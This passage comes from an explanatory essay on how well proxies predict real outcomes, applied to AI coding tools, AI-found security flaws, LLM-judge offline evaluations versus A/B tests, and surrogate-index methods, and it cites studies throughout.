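The maintainers would have merged only 68 percent of the human changes, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore scaled its results so that 68 percent counts as 100 percent. On that scale, the models' acceptance rate was still 24 points below their test score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of these broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which users would notice. Others ignored the project's style or standards, which users wouldn't notice directly, though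 messy code makes later work harder.

Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. The maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of those problems. Failure may not be as informative on every benchmark. OpenAI warns that tests can reject valid solutions, because developers often write them to check one particular change.

The models had one attempt at each problem, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model tested came out in September 2025, and much stronger models have followed. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. So there is little evidence that the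 gap is widening.

### Do developers finish sooner?

Even when a maintainer accepts a change made with AI, the developer saves time only if producing it took less work than writing it unaided. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

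| | Time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured result** | **19% more (2 to 39% more)** |

The developers were good at judging how long a task would take. Their forecasts for tasks with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI made them faster or slower, both before and after using it. Their forecasts resemble a proxy with individual-level surrogacy but not trial-level surrogacy.

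Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They knew their projects very well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues caution that AI could still save time in small new projects or unfamiliar code.

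In February, METR (2026) reported early results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and 47 new recruits took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change, and METR considers the data unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

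Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Holding back tasks can make the measured saving too small, as an invented example shows. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't affect the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20 percent. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers the remaining seven, where AI cuts the total from 14 hours to 13, a saving of about 7 percent.

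METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 20 percent speedup after adjusting for selection, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. Other problems were that one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and that some found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

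METR has since also used other methods, including a May 2026 survey that asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced (METR, 2026). The distinction is useful, but METR acknowledges that people have trouble answering such questions accurately, as the developers in the first trial did.

### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

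AI probably caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers in the same month to allow for changes across the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

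Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer roughly doubled. The larger change was in how the company checked its code. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
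|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is reassuring, but the measure has the same weakness as the share of cancers found late, because a share can fall while the number of failures grows if the total grows faster. He and colleagues estimate that reversals per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests per developer by a factor of 1.8, so the share fell but users had more faulty changes to contend with. Reversals also leave out faults that developers haven't noticed, and developers were examining less of the code.

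Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, but the data don't show whether these repaired old faults or new ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they can't rule out a slower decline because they didn't directly measure defects, outages or how hard the code was to maintain.

Other evidence on human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public projects of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found signs in interviews that teams adopt AI reviewers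 because they have too much code to check. If so, producing more code would be reducing human review.

### From code to releases and users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

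| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| **Releases** | **10%** | **20%** |

With autonomous agents added to both of these tools, commits rose by 180 percent in total and releases by about 30 percent. Developers may adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these figures. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at Docker, a tool without AI, and found commits rose by 23 percent after developers adopted it. That is much less than the rise with interactive agents, so busy periods probably don't explain most of the effect on commits. They could explain more of the 20 percent rise in releases.

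The researchers then looked for new software in four online stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome browser extensions more than doubled, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. There was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the stores. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Among Chrome extensions, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

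### Why do the gains shrink?

A shortage of human attention probably explains much of the drop between code and releases. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge. Demirer and colleagues describe such bottlenecks with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output is multiplied by A, the model multiplies the next stage's output by G:

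G = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.25 represents human effort, which stays the same. The power of −3 means that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. Even if AI produced unlimited code, G could not exceed about 1.59, so the next stage would grow by at most 59 percent. For autocomplete, lines of code rose by 228 percent, so A is 3.28. The formula predicts a 54 percent rise in files changed, and the actual rise was 51 percent. Applied four more times, it predicts a 9 percent rise in releases, which actually rose by 10 percent.

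The close fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the formula's two parameters to match these same figures. The fit shows only that bottlenecks could have produced the pattern. Some of the extra lines may also be padding, since AI agents tend to write longer code than people do. A count of releases can also understate progress, because a release with ten improvements counts the same as a release with one.

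Bottlenecks in review can't explain why total use stayed flat, because the new apps had already reached the stores. Slow discovery by users is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers measured every month's apps at the same age, so an ordinary delay would have affected the apps of 2024 just as much. Delay could still matter if developers need several versions to make an app worth using, but the data end barely a year after interactive agents became common, which is too soon to tell.

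Low quality would explain both the flat total and the growing share of apps that almost nobody uses. Crowding would also explain them, if more apps of the same quality compete for a fixed amount of attention. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. But their claim that the evidence rules out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers is too strong. An app with nine ratings may have many more than nine users, and a tool that someone builds for personal use can be valuable even if nobody else uses it.

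The store data also leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to apps that people already use. Most of the benefit may come from those improvements, and the flat download counts for new apps don't measure them. An MIT Sloan article reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the bottlenecks. That could raise the number of releases, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone a reason to use them.

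### Discovered flaws as a detection rate

AI can also search existing software for security flaws. The number it finds is a detection rate, much like the number of cancers a screening programme finds. This is only an analogy, and the sources on software security don't make it. The target outcome is fewer successful attacks. Finding a flaw helps only if attackers would have used it and the people running the software install a fix before attackers do.

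Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in a program that runs on 100 servers. Without the search, attackers would have found 50 of them and used each one against all 100 servers. The developers fix all 1,000, but publishing the fixes alerts attackers to flaws they didn't know about.

| | Flaws attackers use | Servers not updated in time | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Search, attackers learn nothing new | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
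| Search, attackers learn of 40 more | 90 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Search, attackers learn of 60 more | 110 | 50 | 5,500 |
| The same, with faster updates | 110 | 20 | 2,200 |

The search finds 1,000 flaws in each of the last four rows, but its effect ranges from cutting attacks by more than half to increasing them by 10 percent. The fourth row is a surrogate paradox because fixing flaws generally protects servers, yet the search leaves them worse off. The same search has a large benefit when more servers are updated in time.

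In the second row, 950 of the 1,000 flaws would never have harmed anyone, so fixing them is like treating overdiagnosed cancers. Someone has to check each report, write and test a fix, and install it on every server, and the fix can introduce new faults. Reports of flaws that don't exist also take up time, like false positives in screening, and they compete with AI-written code for the same scarce reviewers.

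### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Many of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. Security researchers auditing it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October.

Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Someone had also published a working exploit that week, and security agencies told operators to install the fixes or take their systems offline (Kelly, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*, 2026).

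The response took up operators' time even when nobody had broken into their sites. InfoQ describes operators spending the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed.

*PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that some of the world's biggest websites said hackers had targeted them. Those statements don't show how many attacks succeeded. Whether the audits kept that number down depends on what attackers would have done without them. If attackers had found the flaws independently, the audits gave defenders a chance to respond. If they learned of the flaws only because word of the researchers' findings leaked, the discovery set off the attacks. The early attempts fit either explanation, and there is no comparison group without the audits.

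Counting fixes would not settle the matter either. Days after the emergency release, experts disclosed another serious flaw related to PHP2Shell, and it did not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which remained because an earlier PHP2Shell fix was incomplete. A tally would show nine critical flaws fixed in a month, even though one of those fixes completed an earlier fix already in the count.

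### Attackers adapt and tumours don't

The comparison with screening fails in an important respect because a flaw, unlike a tumour that would never have caused harm, can become dangerous if an attacker finds it and thinks it worth using. Attackers can search for flaws with the same AI tools as defenders.

In the invented example, better tools might let attackers find and use 500 of the 1,000 flaws on their own. Without a search by defenders, there would be 50,000 attacks. With the search, and with half of the servers updated in time, there would be 28,000, even if the fixes alerted attackers to 60 more flaws. The search that did harm in the table's fourth row would now prevent 22,000 attacks. Because better tools could let attackers find more flaws on their own, records of how many flaws they used in the past may understate the danger of leaving a flaw unfixed today.

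Fixing an unimportant flaw is also usually less harmful than treating a harmless cancer. A single fix can protect every server that installs it, while removing a tumour helps one patient at most. The case for searching for software flaws is therefore stronger than the case for screening for cancer, provided that developers can write fixes and operators can install them about as fast as AI finds the flaws.

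The share of affected systems that have the fix before the first attack would be a better proxy than the number of flaws found. For PHP2Shell, that share was zero because the first recorded attempt came before the fix existed. But attempts can fail, so even this measure would need checking against the number of systems that attackers broke into.

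## When can test scores replace a live experiment on an AI product?

Companies with large online products can check a proxy against far more experiments than cancer researchers can. Before releasing a change to everyone, they often run an *A/B test*, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting three days to three months.

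An *offline evaluation*, which scores an AI product on stored tasks without involving real users, can give developers a faster answer than an A/B test. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when that score is good enough for a team to skip the A/B test. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, adapts the method statisticians use to check surrogate endpoints against past drug trials, treating each past product change as a trial. The method compares each change's effect on the offline score with its effect on users.

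### Four kinds of evidence for a score

Schultzberg's main example is an invented AI agent that answers customer support requests. An LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's output, decides whether each sampled reply resolves the request correctly. The online outcome is the share of requests truly resolved, meaning the customer neither needs a human nor gets in touch again within seven days. Evidence that the judge's score is valid can come from four levels.

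| Level | Question about the support agent | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Does the judge agree with people about whether a reply is correct? | Human labels on replies |
| Cross-system | Do people also prefer the models that score higher? | Benchmark rankings and human preferences |
| Unit | Within one experiment, does a user's score account for the change's whole effect on that user? | Score and outcome for the same users |
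| Trial | Do changes that raise the score more also raise the resolution rate more? | Both effects for many past changes |

Developers usually check the output and cross-system levels. But even if a judge agrees with people about every reply, the team may improve replies in ways that don't affect whether customers come back. Rankings of very different models are also weak evidence about the effect of a small change to one product.

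Prentice's criterion is a unit-level test. A team normally can't check it offline, because it scores stored tasks but measures outcomes in live users. Even meeting the criterion wouldn't be enough. Suppose every change raises the score by one or two points, and the score fully accounts for the effect on users within each experiment, so the criterion is always met. If a higher score leads to better outcomes in half of the experiments and worse outcomes in the other half, a team that knows only the gain in the score can't predict better than chance whether a change will help users. To predict that, the team needs the trial-level relationship between gains in the score and effects on users.

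### Release, drop or test

Under Schultzberg's rule, a team uses comparable past changes to estimate the chance that a new change will help users. It releases the change without an A/B test if the chance that it fails to help is at most 10 percent, drops it if the chance that it helps is at most 10 percent, and runs an A/B test otherwise. A more cautious team can set a limit below 10 percent.

To apply the rule, the team first has to learn how a change's effect on the score relates to its effect on the resolution rate. In the example, it has records of 200 past changes. The true effects on the score average 0.5 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and the true effects on the resolution rate average 0.05 points, with a variance of 0.09. The true trial-level R² is 0.6, so effects on the score account for 60 percent of the variation in effects on the resolution rate.

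The records contain only estimates of these effects. Noise adds 1 to the variance of the score effects, so 4/5 of the variation in the records is real. It adds 0.09 to the variance of the online effects, so half of that variation is real. If the team simply correlates the two columns, it will find an R² of about:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

If a team relied on this figure, it might abandon a useful score. But the team knows roughly how noisy each estimate is, so it can subtract the variance due to noise from each observed variance, which brings the R² back to about 0.6.

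In the simulated cancer screening trials, noise created a false relationship because the two estimates shared errors. The support team scores stored tasks and measures outcomes in live users, so its errors should be unrelated. If it scored the same conversations that the A/B test measures, the two estimates would again share errors. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.5 between the errors gave an estimated R² of 0.98 when the true value was 0.6.

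The team can now predict a new change's online effect from its measured gain in the score, x:

predicted effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The slope, 0.093, is the covariance of the true effects (0.465) divided by the variance of measured gains (4 + 1). A noisier evaluation would make the slope flatter, because more of any large gain would be luck. The actual effect varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, the risk of no benefit is 10 percent when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. Solving for x gives the threshold:

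x = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94

The team therefore releases a change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points and, by the same calculation, drops it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points. A one-point gain is far too small to justify release, because a change with that gain still has about a 33 percent chance of not helping.

This threshold is the surrogate threshold effect from medicine, applied to a single product change. The table shows how the threshold depends on the true R² when the risk limit is fixed at 10 percent.

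| True R² | Release above | Released | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| **0.6** | **2.94 points** | **13.7%** | **5.8%** | **80.5%** |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

With an R² of 0.6, which would be respectable in medicine, the score can replace a live test for only about 20 percent of decisions. Even with an R² of 0.9, more than half of the changes still need a live test. Most product changes have small effects, and when the predicted effect is small, the true effect could easily be positive or negative. Halving the evaluation's noise helps somewhat, lowering the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36 points.

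These figures assume that the team knows the true averages and variances, but a real team has to estimate them from its records. In simulations with a 5 percent risk limit and records of 200 past changes, 13 percent of the records produced a rule that exceeded the limit.

Many teams also run A/B tests only on changes that have passed an offline check, so their records leave out the changes that scored low. The remaining scores vary so little that subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the records contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes a true R² of 0.6 look like 1. A team can correct for this selection if it knows which check was applied.

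### When the judge treats two versions differently

An LLM judge's mistakes do little harm if it makes them at the same rates on both versions of a product. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of correct replies and rejects 95 percent of incorrect ones, whichever version of a support agent wrote them. If the new version raises the true share of correct replies from 63 to 65 percent, the share of replies the judge passes should rise by about 1.7 percentage points, close to the true gain of 2.

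| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really correct | 63.00% | 65.00% | +2.00 |
| Passed by an equally accurate judge | 58.55% | 60.25% | +1.70 |
| Passed by a judge that accepts only 87% of the new version's correct replies | 58.55% | 58.30% | **−0.25** |

The judge that is equally accurate on both versions shrinks every gain by 15 percent, which doesn't affect the R² if the shrinkage is the same for all changes. But if the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a correct reply from the new version, perhaps because of its style, a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points.

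Scoring more replies wouldn't help, because the team would only be measuring the wrong number more precisely. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy may differ by up to three points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2.

LLM judges can favour answers from their own model family or from models that behave similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that found this, including some that adjusted for the quality of the answers. The adjustment is important because a judge from a strong family may prefer that family's answers simply because they are better. A weak judge may also choose wrong answers on hard questions, no matter who wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts as bias only the extra chance that a judge prefers its own wrong answer, compared with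 the chance that it prefers an equally poor answer from a similar model.

The danger is greatest when a product team replaces the underlying model. A new prompt may leave the style of the replies unchanged, but a new model could make the agent more or less similar to the judge's model family.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of replies from both versions, and to estimate the judge's accuracy on each version. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) makes a similar calculation with public comparisons between the model Alpaca-13B and its rivals, measuring how often each judge agrees with people when they prefer Alpaca and how often it agrees when they prefer the rival. A single figure for overall agreement would hide any difference between the two rates.

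### What happened with real data

Schultzberg tried the rule on headline experiments from Upworthy, a US media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article. Schultzberg excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, which left 183 headline changes, each from a different test. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the online outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

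The R² was 0.023 after correction for noise. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so noise can't explain the low figure. The rule would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the A/B test, so every headline had to be tested.

This is a weak test of offline evaluation, because the score measured informativeness and the outcome was clicks. A headline that gives away the point may leave readers with less reason to click. The result is useful because it shows that the rule can detect a poor proxy, but it doesn't show that the rule leads to good decisions with a better one. Schultzberg reports no real case in which the rule led to a release.

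A better-matched score did much better at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. LLM judges checked its conversations for specific failures, such as not looking up the delivery data. The researchers compared the change in the failure rate with the change in customer satisfaction, measured by a survey straight after each conversation.

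Compared with the original agent, the two best versions reduced failures by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by as much as 37 points. Another version barely improved on either measure. Gupta and colleagues conclude that offline evaluation "reliably predicts production impact".

That is too strong for a comparison of eleven versions of one agent, and the team reports no correlation coefficient. The versions also built on one another. The original could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a human, while later ones could track deliveries and order a new card. Each addition could raise both measures, so the versions are not independent tests of the score. The team also used the scores to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked those too.

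The relationship differed across Nubank's other agents, so it may not carry over to a new product. For an agent that helps customers with overdue debts, satisfaction rose by 40 points while failures fell by only 3.5 points. For one that explains credit limits, two kinds of failure fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5 points. The judges checked different things for each agent, so a point on one agent's score isn't equivalent to a point on another's.

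*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an LLM's overall scores for proposed product strategies and their results in A/B tests. The square of that correlation is about 0.45, far above the headline result. Offline scores can evidently help predict online results, but how much they help depends on the score, the outcome and the kind of change.

### Why unlike changes should not share one rule

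Combining prompt edits, new search methods and new models in one analysis can create a relationship between test scores and live results that doesn't exist for any one type of change. Teams may be tempted to combine them because few have hundreds of similar changes on record.

Take two equally common kinds of change. Changes of one kind lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, and changes of the other kind raise both by 3 points. Within each kind, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so the R² is zero. In the combined data, the gap between the groups adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

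R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The score seems excellent, but it only distinguishes one kind of change from the other, which the team could do without a score. It doesn't help the team choose between two prompt edits.

Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic mixture, in which the R² was 0.72 for one kind of change and 0.02 for the other. The R² for both kinds together was 0.27, which is not accurate for either. A rule fitted to both kinds had a 5 percent risk limit, but 10.6 percent of the changes of the second kind that it released failed to help. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have sent all of them to an A/B test.

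Teams should therefore define their categories before looking at the results, and check whether the slope is the same in each. This check will miss differences between groups that nobody thought to separate. In another simulation, one change in five belonged to a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² for the whole set was nearly right, but 26 percent of released changes failed to help, well above the limit of 10 percent.

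### Why the team has to keep testing

The support team now runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and 2.94, so it no longer collects the evidence that would show whether the rule still works outside that range. It never learns what happened to users after the changes it released on the score alone, and a mistake in one of those releases affects every user.

Schultzberg simulates a team that considers 150 changes per round. From the seventh round on, the largest gains in the score bring users smaller benefits instead of larger ones, as could happen if developers learned to tailor their changes to the judge. The team still releases about 19 changes a round, but about six of them (31 percent) now fail to help users. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs, because those tests mostly cover moderate gains, where the relationship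 between score and benefit has changed little.

A team can address this by running A/B tests on a random sample of its releases anyway. When the team audited 40 percent of its releases this way, it detected the problem in 96 percent of runs, typically three to four rounds after the problem began. Unhelpful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The sample has to be random because a team that audits only the changes it doubts will learn little about the others.

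Audits bring back some of the live tests that the score would have replaced. If the team releases 13.7 percent of changes based on the score and audits 40 percent of those, about 5.5 percent of all changes return to live testing. Only about 14 percent of all changes then avoid an A/B test altogether, including those the team drops. The audits needn't delay a release, though, since a small group of users can keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one.

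### Shortening the experiment instead of skipping it

Other methods keep the live experiment but end it early. The best known is the surrogate index, which combines several early measures into a prediction of the final outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) uses two datasets. The analyst estimates a weight for each early measure from an older dataset that also contains the final outcome. The analyst then applies those weights to the early measures in the new experiment, which records the treatment but not the final outcome.

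Suppose that in the older data, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on finishing school is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points.

This prediction requires random assignment, or an adjustment that makes up for its absence. It also requires that Prentice's criterion hold and that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Comparability would be doubtful if, as in an example from a World Bank blog post, researchers measured the early effects of job training in Guatemala but used Mexican records to link early employment to later employment.

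Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the late 1980s. They hid the long-term results of the randomised trial in Riverside and predicted them using data on people from three other places. Those results were average employment and earnings over nine years.

| Effect of the programme in Riverside | Employment rate | Quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured over nine years** | **6.4 points** | **$249** |
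| Surrogate index, first six quarters | 6.1 points | $239 |
| Simple average of the first six quarters | 11.7 points | $327 |

The programme's effect faded, so the simple average overstated the long-term gain in employment by more than 80 percent. The index corrected for this because, in the older data too, early employment only partly predicted later employment.

The close match overstates the method's accuracy a little. The nine-year average includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known. The match also depends on using six quarters. With four, the index predicted a gain of only 4.7 points, and someone waiting for results at the time wouldn't have known which figure to trust. Athey and colleagues' test found no clear violation of Prentice's criterion at six quarters, but it rejected comparability. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with anything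 from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4. They recommend building a library of indices that have worked in several studies, because one success can't show that the assumptions will hold next time.

Online companies can use a simpler surrogate, early readings of the outcome itself. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of Netflix experiments to predict results over 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 percent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that always reported "no effect" would have matched the 79 percent of 63-day results that were not significant.

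The launch figures are more useful. The early prediction identified 65 percent of the changes that had a significant benefit after 63 days. Of the changes a company would have launched based on the prediction, 79 percent had such a benefit and none did significant harm. A company may well accept those error rates if it can run many short tests instead of a few long ones.

When a company has several early measures to choose from, the best choice depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, rate a proxy by how well its measured effect tracks the true long-term effect:

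quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of the proxy's true effects)

Suppose proxy A has a true correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, but its noise variance is eight times the variance of its true effects. Its quality is 0.9/√9 = 0.30. Proxy B has a true correlation of only 0.5, but its noise variance is half the variance of its true effects, so its quality is 0.5/√1.5 = 0.41, which makes it the better choice. In an experiment with ten times as many users, each proxy's noise variance falls to a tenth, and A becomes the better choice, with a quality of 0.67 compared with 0.49 for B.

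Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system, combining three measures with weights that depended on the size of each test. On held-out tests, the combination scored 0.30 for quality, a modest improvement over 0.28 for an older way of combining the measures and 0.26 for the best single measure. Like Schultzberg, they assume that the next experiment will resemble the past ones. When Netflix adopted a new proxy, it checked the proxy against 123 past tests selected for their similarity to the tests it planned to run, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

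All of these methods address an easier problem than Schultzberg's, because real people have already experienced the treatment. A judge's opinion of a stored reply isn't part of a customer's behavior in the way that two weeks of viewing is part of two months of viewing.

### Do hundreds of experiments answer the objections from cancer screening?

Having more experiments solves some of the problems. The screening researchers often had too few trials of a given cancer to tell a strong relationship from none, but a team with 200 comparable experiments can estimate the relationship much more precisely.

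Running more experiments doesn't remove the bias from shared errors, but online companies have good ways of dealing with it. To demonstrate the bias, Sigerson and colleagues describe reshuffling which users count as treated. This makes every true effect zero, yet two measures taken from the same users still seem to move together across experiments. Companies can make the errors independent by splitting each experiment's users at random and measuring the proxy in one half and the outcome in the other. Screening researchers could do the same in principle, but each trial has so few deaths that they would lose too much precision.

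Like the fitted line that did better in the simulated screening trials, Schultzberg's rule is based on what a gain of a given size predicts, rather than on a correlation alone.

The hardest objection is that a new change may affect the outcome in a way that no past change did. In the screening example, attendance predicted the benefit in every past trial, but not in a new programme that couldn't follow up its positive results. Similarly, suppose none of the 200 past changes to the support agent affected how fast it replied. A new model then writes better answers but takes a minute longer, and customers give up waiting. The judge scores only the text, so the score rises while the resolution rate falls. Data from another 200 past changes that didn't affect speed would make the team more confident in the wrong prediction.

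Users can also change their behaviour in response to a new version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, while real users adjust what they write to the model's replies. If a new version asks a good follow-up question, a live customer can answer it, but in a test on stored requests there is no one to answer. Simulated users can reply, though not necessarily as real users would.

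Product teams can at least discover such failures much sooner than screening researchers can. A random audit can reveal a fall in the resolution rate within weeks, and the team can then restore the old version. A screening trial may need ten years to count deaths, and nobody can undo an unnecessary operation.

There are also fewer comparable experiments than the totals suggest. Sigerson and colleagues consulted experts, who generally agreed that a surrogate works well only among experiments of the same class, so a surrogate learned from changes to notifications could badly mislead a team that is changing how content is ranked. Schultzberg began with 4,873 headline experiments and ended with 9 to 27 in each category, too few to tell whether the score worked in any category.

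Finally, the result of an A/B test is usually a proxy too. Cancer trials can count deaths, but a typical A/B test ends long before anyone knows whether users are better off, or even whether they will stay. The experts thought it rare for an effect to change direction later, but they knew of little systematic evidence, and teams usually stop clearly bad experiments early, so the long ones are not a representative sample. They said reversals are more common for some kinds of change, including changes to the quality of content. Facebook once removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A team relying on an offline score that perfectly predicted the one-month result would have removed the checks.

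## Why does a proxy that once worked stop working?

Past drug trials and A/B tests support a proxy only for interventions, people and incentives similar to those they studied. The proxy can fail later because a new intervention works differently, the setting has changed, or people have started to aim at the proxy itself.

### A new kind of intervention

Doctors had good reason to trust cholesterol as a proxy for heart disease. Statins lower LDL cholesterol, the "bad" kind, and each fall of 1 mmol per litre (39 mg/dL) lowers the risk of heart attacks and similar events by about 22 percent. People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, also have less heart disease. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, and it improved both measures.

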